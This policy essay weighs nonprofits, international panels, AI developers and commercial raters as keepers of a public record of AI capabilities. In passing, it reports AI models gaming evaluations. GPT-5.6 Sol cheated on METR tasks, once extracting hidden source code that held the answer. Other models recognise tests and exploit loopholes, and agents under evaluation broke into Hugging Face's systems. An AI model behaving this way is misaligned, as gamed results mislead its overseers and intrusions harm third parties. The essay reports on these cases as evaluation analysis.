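METR has had trouble keeping its measure working. In May 2026 it added a notice that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, METR (2026) gave three estimates for the same model and stood behind none of them. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

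| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than a year of non-stop work. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This is a serious weakness for a public record, because the measure became least reliable when readers most wanted an answer.

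The November update was partly an attempt to fix this. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that need judgement and have no answer a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the working-week figure describes work with a checkable result, and it would be a mistake to extend it to a researcher's choice of what to study next.

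Two outside analyses show which parts of the older chart are reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the human times. METR averages only successful attempts, and taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed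 by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, which is the figure newspapers usually report.

### Power, accountability and a narrow community

A nonprofit can't compel AI developers to cooperate. METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but it did so voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR concedes much of this. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on confidential information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust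 formal oversight".

A nonprofit has no legal right to test a model, which is a good argument against using one as an inspector. The argument is weaker against a nonprofit that keeps a record of released models, because it can buy access like any other customer, and Epoch's index depends mostly on such access. Government institutes have the same problem. The White House's intervention in September showed that UK AISI has no legal right to test a model either.

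Accountability is a harder problem. Voters can't elect or remove the people who run Epoch or METR. If METR changed its method or dropped its chart, no parliamentary committee could insist on an explanation, as British MPs can with UK AISI through its ministers. That matters because the chart is influential. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because they expect that AI may replace whole departments, and that both optimists and pessimists cite the chart as proof, although it measures neither job losses nor the chance of a takeover.

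One reply is that a tracker makes no decisions. Governments still decide what to do about a model, and voters can punish them for it. Accountability through ministers also has a drawback, since ministers often prefer to keep findings private. CAISI was fully answerable to an elected administration, which silenced it.

Readers can also hold a nonprofit accountable if it publishes enough for them to check its work. METR publicly corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and Fithian and ErnestScribbler could recalculate the horizons because METR had released its results. But not all the data was public. ErnestScribbler suspected that METR might have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could change the doubling time, but had to ask METR for the data to check.

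Open data lets critics redo a nonprofit's calculations, but the nonprofit still chooses what to measure. METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and Sevilla admits that Epoch has an "opinionated view" about which questions matter. UK AISI, which answers to a wider public, found out how many people in Britain use AI for emotional support. Governments can pay nonprofits for missing measurements, and Epoch has already done work for the UK's science and technology department. But a nonprofit would still decide which commissions to accept.

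Small staffs further limit which questions these nonprofits can study. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. A time-horizon test takes them at least a week or two, and METR warns against treating its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". In May 2026 its chart had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch covers more models because it can reuse other people's results. A small group is also a tempting target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

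Critics mostly object to the evaluators' backgrounds and connections. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members and donors regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. It found that, with a few exceptions, the members belong to one network that grew on effective altruist money, and that the same people recur on their boards. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those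 employees.

The community is less uniform than this suggests. One of Epoch's founders left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users, while another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which wants to automate human work. METR also doesn't seem to be trying to frighten the public. An alarmist group could have led with the 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR told readers not to rely on it. In November it reported that models still do badly at judgement, which sceptics had long suspected. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by that result, called the move to more open-ended tests a welcome change.

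People who report their results honestly can still share a blind spot about what to test. METR's staff worry about AI systems that take over AI research, so many of the tasks in the new update come from AI research. If the public record rested on METR's chart alone, readers would learn much more about whether AI can do METR's work than about whether it can do the work of a nurse or a tax inspector.

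## The case for universities and international scientific panels

Universities and international panels can draw on more people, from many more fields and countries, than METR or Epoch AI. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, and one of its two chairs, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist. Where academic freedom is secure, professors can publish findings that a minister or a company dislikes without losing their jobs. Academic journals also ask other specialists to check papers for mistakes before publishing them.

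The most ambitious part of the case draws on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 so that scientists would report to them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the scientists write long reports from peer-reviewed research, and representatives of 195 states then approve a short summary line by line. A government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the findings later, and officials can use them directly in policy.

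Winning this acceptance is slow, with an IPCC cycle typically taking five to seven years. Some critics also say the panel makes its predictions too optimistic in order to reach a compromise. An AI panel that had started such a cycle when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would finish in late 2027 at the earliest. The existing international AI panels have therefore kept the scientists but dropped the line-by-line approval.

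### Stanford's AI Index and HELM

Stanford University's AI Index has appeared since 2017. The ninth edition, published in April 2026, has chapters on research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the index as an independent initiative within the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to a reader's notes on the edition at jc-aiwiki, its supporting partners include Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and its data partners include Epoch AI.

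The index's strength is its breadth. Readers can look up whether better models have changed hiring, hospitals or public opinion in one place, and compare the results with earlier years. But it mostly gathers other people's measurements, which can become unreliable. One of the headline results in 2026 was a jump from 60 to nearly 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing real software, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. Two months before the index came out, OpenAI had said that this benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

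HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) does its own testing. Another Stanford centre, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, launched it in 2022 with 30 models and 42 scenarios, which are uses such as answering questions or summarising news. For the 16 core scenarios it scored accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, toxicity and efficiency. Until then, developers and researchers had tested the average model on fewer than a fifth of those core scenarios, and HELM raised the figure to 96 per cent. Testing nearly every model on the same scenarios lets readers compare the results directly, without statistical methods for linking scores from different tests. The centre also published the prompts and the models' answers, so outsiders could check its scoring.

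Running every model on every test was affordable when a test was a set of short questions. It is much less affordable when an agent may work for hours on a single test, and a university has to find the money for every new model. HELM has no fixed publication date, and Stanford has since added separate leaderboards for subjects such as medicine and safety.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 asked for a shared account of scientific knowledge about advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter "key updates" followed in autumn 2025, and the second edition came out on 3 February 2026.

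No country can veto the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules for the first report, gives the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Countries nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. Members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. Ireland's representative did this with the interim report, complaining that its general tone was "excessively negative".

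The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), works in much the same way. Outside specialists read early drafts, then advisers, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies reviewed a combined draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers decided which comments to accept. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only".

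The British government still has a large part in the report. The secretariat, which handles administration and editing, consists of nine people from UK AISI and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The Crown owns the copyright, and the British AI minister wrote one of the forewords. If a future government lost interest, most of the secretariat would have to come from elsewhere.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, including China, which doesn't belong to the network of AI institutes. The United States didn't nominate one, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities.

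A synthesis like this can make judgements that a table of scores can't, including ones that don't depend on any one model. For example, Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test or exploit its loopholes. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

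### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let countries take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, Newsday reported.

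The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the panel (2026), its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel had full discretion over the text, which represents a broad consensus, though no member has to agree with every point. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the work, and a UN office served as secretariat. The next annual report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

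A worldwide panel notices things American and British trackers tend to miss. For instance, it points out that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An English-language capability index would not measure this error or its correction.

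The Assembly also limited the panel's mandate to non-military matters, which the panel interprets as excluding chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. AI's abilities in these areas are among those that governments most want to track, and UK AISI tests for some of them.

The United States voted against the panel's membership, and it has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to an outside estimate that the panel cites. The large vote in favour therefore does not amount to general acceptance. The panel has also faced questions about its independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties to donors who financed the AI companies the panel assesses. This is one outlet's investigation, but such a story can do more damage to a body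 that presents itself as neutral than to a company.

### The OECD's indicators

In June 2025 the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which its experts had developed over several years. The indicators consist of nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and the handling of physical objects. Each scale has five levels, with the fifth equivalent to human ability. The OECD rated the AI of late 2024 at level two or three on every scale.

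A minister can understand "level three out of five, where five is human" more easily than a score of 174 on Epoch's index, and the description of each level shows which abilities are still missing. But a scale with only five levels from very simple systems to human ability is less precise. Models can improve for a long time without changing level, and experts have to judge when a model has reached the next one.

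### Carnegie's plan for two reports

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how these efforts should fit together. Pouget and colleagues, who wrote up the ideas, concluded that no single institution could do the whole job. A report that covers every country's concerns takes longer to produce, but one limited to the most advanced models loses the support of countries that care more about sharing in AI's benefits. A report that relies only on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves.

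They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one at least yearly, on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing its questions. The faster report needed a permanent host, and the workshop's organisers compared three:

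| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council is a nongovernmental body that coordinates scientific organisations around the world. Its weakness was funding, which often comes project by project. The OECD had a long record of yearly technical reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial indications, and their rating of the institutes' resistance to political disputes looks generous after the White House's intervention against UK AISI in September.

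Both reports now exist, though neither took quite the form that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UN panel's scientists write a report every year without government approval. This process is closer to that of the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments review drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and AI is tied up with economic and security interests. Because governments didn't have to approve the UN report line by line, it came quickly, but it lacks the political commitment that such approval produces.

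The faster report continues as the International AI Safety Report, but none of the three hosts has taken it over. Pouget and colleagues had advised keeping the British-led process going until something else was ready, and it is still running two years later. The two reports are coordinated. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, at least two more scientists have worked on both, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped subjects such as bias and copyright partly to complement the UN panel. This coordination avoids duplication, but a government that distrusts Bengio's views on AI risk now has a reason to discount both reports.

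### A consortium that would do the testing

Scientific panels review evidence that others must produce. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body to coordinate the production of that evidence, with both AI developers and outside evaluators as members. It would decide which risk evaluations mattered most, assign them to evaluators, accredit those evaluators and protect their independence.

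They argued that the existing arrangements wasted effort. In September 2023 they listed only six outside evaluators of large-scale risks, and they thought that the ones working with leading developers concentrated on extreme dangers and neglected others, such as harm to economies. Evaluators also had trouble sharing what they knew, and could end up competing to be the least demanding. A central consortium would simplify coordination. If 20 developers, evaluators and regulators each dealt with all the others, they would need 190 relationships, but only 20 if they all dealt with the consortium.

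Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested starting with feedback, more research and workshops, followed by a final proposal and a search for funding. Three years later, governments have the institutes' network, developers have the Frontier Model Forum, and evaluators have the AI Evaluator Forum, but none of these is the joint consortium they had in mind. That consortium would include the companies being tested, so its rules on who chooses the evaluator would matter more than its membership list. It was meant to manage risk, and a public record of results would have been a by-product.

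### How old the results are on publication day

Critics of panels and yearly reports mostly object that AI moves too fast for them. The dates partly bear this out.

| Report | Published | Newest evidence on AI's abilities | What had come out since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators, trial version | June 2025 | Late 2024 | DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 |
| International AI Safety Report | 3 February 2026 | Published before December 2025 | GPT-5.2, in December |
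| AI Index | 13 April 2026 | Many yearly counts end with 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April |
| UN preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | Benchmark chart ends in April or May 2026 | GPT-5.6, in limited preview from June |

The UN panel was the quickest, and its benchmark results were about two months old. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days after governments finished discussing the panel's report in Geneva (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). By comparison, Epoch took two days to score Claude Fable 5.2.

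If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every T months, results that are d months old understate it by a factor of 2^(d/T). The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. At that rate, two-month-old results are too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, which matters little given the wide margins of error on METR's figures. But readers use a yearly report until the next one replaces it, and by then its results are about 14 months old and too low by a factor of 4 to 11. Faster editing would do little about this, because most of the delay comes from the interval between editions.

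Peer review also adds delay. METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025, and the UN panel cites the same work from conference proceedings dated 2026. By the time a reviewed version is in print, newer models have usually made its numbers out of date, though not necessarily its method. Both international panels accept some research that hasn't been peer reviewed, so in practice their claim to rigour depends on their scientists' judgement of the sources.

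Panels can shorten the wait with interim updates. The International AI Safety Report team said its key updates were meant to give decision-makers timely news between editions. The UN resolution allows for short briefs on particular subjects, and the panel issued one in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the unedited brief on 21 September so that world leaders would have it at their yearly gathering in New York.

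The brief was fast for the United Nations, and much faster than any climate assessment, but it covers only one event. It didn't update the benchmark chart from July, and 40 volunteers with other jobs could hardly do that each time a company released a model.

The better reply is that a synthesis does a different job from a measurement. Mila reports that the UN panel's chairs call their report a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those with no AI industry. Such a government may care less about the latest score than about which conclusions the evidence supports. The panel says, for example, that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15 per cent in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It also lists questions it can't yet answer, such as whether productivity gains on single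 tasks will lead to economy-wide growth. Findings like these are still useful after several model releases.

Descriptions of trends also stay useful for longer than estimates of current ability. In July the UN panel wrote that if progress continued at the same rate, AI agents would soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. By late November, METR's latest results already showed the best models completing tasks that take people about a working week, with a 50 per cent success rate. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February that agents could reliably do some half-hour programming tasks. That estimate now looks very dated, even though "reliably" is a stricter standard than METR's.

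Even on this argument, a panel can't keep the running record itself. It needs others to test the models, and the panels rely heavily on a few of the same sources. The UN panel's benchmark chart uses Epoch AI's data, Epoch also supplies data to the AI Index, and an Epoch researcher helped write the International AI Safety Report. An error in Epoch's data, or a gap if Epoch closed, would spread to reports with far more official standing. Agreement between these reports is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since similar curves in several of them may come from a single set of measurements.

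## The case for AI developers and commercial evaluators

One could argue that AI developers should keep the public record because they already hold most of what would go into it. Even the panels and nonprofits that check developers depend on them for much of their evidence, and outsiders can't test a model that a company is still training. Commercial evaluators, which sell model ratings to businesses that use the models, are the other private candidates.

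### What only a developer can see

A developer measures a model from the start of training, long before any outside tester sees it. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that this measure had improved about seven times faster since February than in the previous three years. Outsiders knew that models were getting better, but without these figures they couldn't see how sharply progress in pretraining had sped up.

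Outside estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models were also far too high, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations.

Developers can also watch AI doing real work in their own offices. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But when agents succeeded at tasks that took them four to eight hours, a person usually had to step in at least once. METR's time horizons come from self-contained tasks, so they can't show how often a colleague has to step in.

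Developers have far more computing power for testing, too. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software to build a private capability index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Epoch's public index uses 41 benchmarks. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because too few results connect Anthropic's private tests to the public ones.

Finally, developers know how to get the best performance from their models. They can switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and they can spend months on a scaffold, whereas METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the most informative tests are also slow and expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes trials in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help.

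This is a strong argument for making developers supply evidence, but a weaker one for letting them interpret it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had to explain an unusually large jump in ability. One worrying possibility was that AI had started to speed up its own development. Anthropic credited human researchers and said it had interviewed them to make sure. In a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were secret. It told some outside reviewers more, but everyone else had to take its word.

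### System cards and disclosure laws

Developers put most of what they disclose about a model in its system card. A system card typically gives the model's scores on well-known benchmarks, often beside those of rivals, and then devotes many more pages to risk. It describes tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, attempts to get around its safeguards, and any signs that it deceives people. It usually also includes outside testers' findings and the precautions that the developer's own safety policy calls for. Each company chooses its own tests and format, so cards from different companies are hard to compare.

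California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Another firm, Goodwin (2025), notes that developers can include all of this in a system card.

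Large developers must also publish a general framework for managing such risks. The framework must cover models they use only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state's emergency office, according to CalMatters, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets similar requirements for developers above the same revenue threshold. They will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act instead requires disclosure to regulators, which informs officials without adding anything to a public record.

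Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and judged it "foundational but limited". For a capability tracker, the law's main limit is that the assessments it requires concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply without publishing any scores in mathematics or programming.

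The law may also cover fewer models than legislators expected. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including later stages such as fine-tuning. If McCandlish's figure counts the same stages, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below the threshold, and Anthropic publishes their system cards by choice. Outsiders can't easily check, because only the developer knows how many calculations the training took.

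### The argument over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that every developer could report: perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better predictors score lower. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss because pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of reducing it.

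Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. If so, the public record should track how well models predict text. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, while Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress. Because pretraining loss describes the raw model, measuring it doesn't require a scaffold or depend on good elicitation.

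*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Publishing these figures showed competitors where OpenAI stood. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues assumed that such information would go only to governments.

Pachocki wanted the numbers to support shared limits, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

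Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The biggest is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the scores that Anthropic's private index gives the same models:

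| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable.

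Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to a Chinese report on the article, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. One could surely make such a model extremely capable, but its perplexity would be poor because it would badly predict ordinary text, which contains the letter.

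The remaining drawback is that if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

A public record based on perplexity would miss some of the progress in AI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved on Epoch's index 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models. OpenAI's history suggests that perplexity can miss even more. As thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely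 changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A record based on that number would have shown almost no progress during the years when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

Readers also can't yet compare perplexity scores across companies. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, while Anthropic used different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even one company's curve can mislead, because changing how a model splits text into tokens changes the score. A neutral host could fix part of this by keeping a secret collection of text and having every developer run its raw models on it. That wouldn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so perplexity makes more sense as a supplement to a capability index than as a replacement.

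Kaplan would keep it in that role and add three other measures: a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures for models that nobody else can use. The most detailed proposal from a developer therefore still relies on outside verification.

### OpenAI's case for a public institution

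OpenAI had made a broader version of that point in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for an American federal law. It argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" but should be made by elected governments, which need reliable information about what frontier models can do. OpenAI adds that officials have little idea how far AI has begun to accelerate its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI can see this better than almost anyone, so if it says that governments need their own view, it is hard to argue that developers' reports are enough.

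The blueprint would make CAISI permanent and, once it had the staff, require it to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Between releases, assessors certified by CAISI would check large developers periodically, including their measurements of self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't want CAISI to be the only evaluator, and companies could still share models with others before or during the government's review.

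The plan also suits OpenAI because federal law would override state laws on the same risks, and CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint that shares its title, warns that the state laws could disappear years before the federal tests are ready. A requirement that lapses when the tester runs late also depends on the tester having enough funding to finish on time. Eight days after OpenAI released its plan, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

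OpenAI proposed that developers disclose CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. The same month, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. If that continued under the new law, the public would learn the government's results only from the companies the government had tested.

### Companies that sell ratings

Artificial Analysis and Arena already publish ratings without waiting for a law. Artificial Analysis started its website in early 2024 to compare the quality, price and speed of AI models. Its public rankings are free. The company earns its money by selling businesses subscriptions to more detailed reports and by running private tests for firms that make AI products. It says that nobody can pay for a place in the rankings.

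Artificial Analysis can rate a model quickly because most of its tests are automatic. Developers also have a reason to help, since a high ranking is good publicity. In July 2025 xAI gave Artificial Analysis early access to Grok 4, and the ratings came out when the model launched.

Buyers rely on Artificial Analysis because it covers price and speed, which governments and nonprofits mostly leave out. A business that answers a million customer emails a month may want the cheapest model that is good enough rather than the most capable one. Several companies may also rent out the same open-weight model at different prices and speeds, so the buyer has to choose a seller too. Artificial Analysis compares these sellers, and says it sometimes tests through accounts that don't reveal its identity, so that a seller can't give it better service than ordinary customers get.

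Arena uses a different method. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The statistics resemble the formula behind capability indexes, with a rival model in place of the task:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If one model's rating is 100 points higher than another's, people can be expected to prefer its answer 64 per cent of the time. A new model gets a rating as soon as enough people have voted, and developers can enter an unreleased model under a code name, so they may know its rating before launch.

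Arena became a company in 2025 and sells evaluations to developers and other businesses. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation and that its evaluation business had annualized revenue of more than $30 million.

Arena is attractive because real people ask the questions, and there is no fixed list of answers for a developer to train on. But people vote for the answers they like and may not notice a mistake that is stated confidently. Researchers have also accused Arena of giving the largest developers an advantage through private testing.

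Commercial evaluators have a good reason to be accurate, because customers who buy the wrong model on their advice may not come back. They are also at least as fast as Epoch, and they reach people who would never open a government report. They are less suited to hosting the main record because they measure what somebody will pay to know. A bank choosing a chatbot has no use for a trial of whether novices can use it to produce a virus. The evaluators' customers also include the developers they rate, which is awkward even when the public rankings aren't for sale.

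### Who chooses the results

The main objection to developers as hosts is that they decide which results the public sees. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about six months more advanced on the benchmarks its maker reported than on CAISI's. In the past year companies have also stopped reporting scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and Understanding AI suggests that this is because the scores had stopped rising. GPT-4.1 got 90.2 per cent in 2025, and errors in about 6.5 per cent of the questions make it hard to get much above 93 without cheating. Dropping a test for that reason is sensible, but a developer can also drop one because its new model did badly on it, and readers of the system card can't tell which reason applied.

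A report commissioned by California's governor compared the danger to the way the tobacco industry distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence. The report concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that companies' claims need independent verification, in a passage quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

In the developers' defense, law and outside checks can limit their discretion. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years. Khan doubts that such rules go far enough, because the developer still writes the safety framework and the report and chooses the redactions. The yearly audit that OpenAI proposes would test whether the company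 had followed its own framework, so an incomplete report could pass. Khan would require developers to file an unredacted copy with a regulator and would give someone the power to settle disputes over redactions.

Outside checks already work fairly well for released models, because Epoch or Artificial Analysis can buy access and run tests the developer left out. They are much rarer for models that companies use only internally. METR has published an independent assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Kaplan's embedded auditors would make such assessments routine, but at present a company has to agree to let outsiders in.

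## The case for a new body or a division of labour

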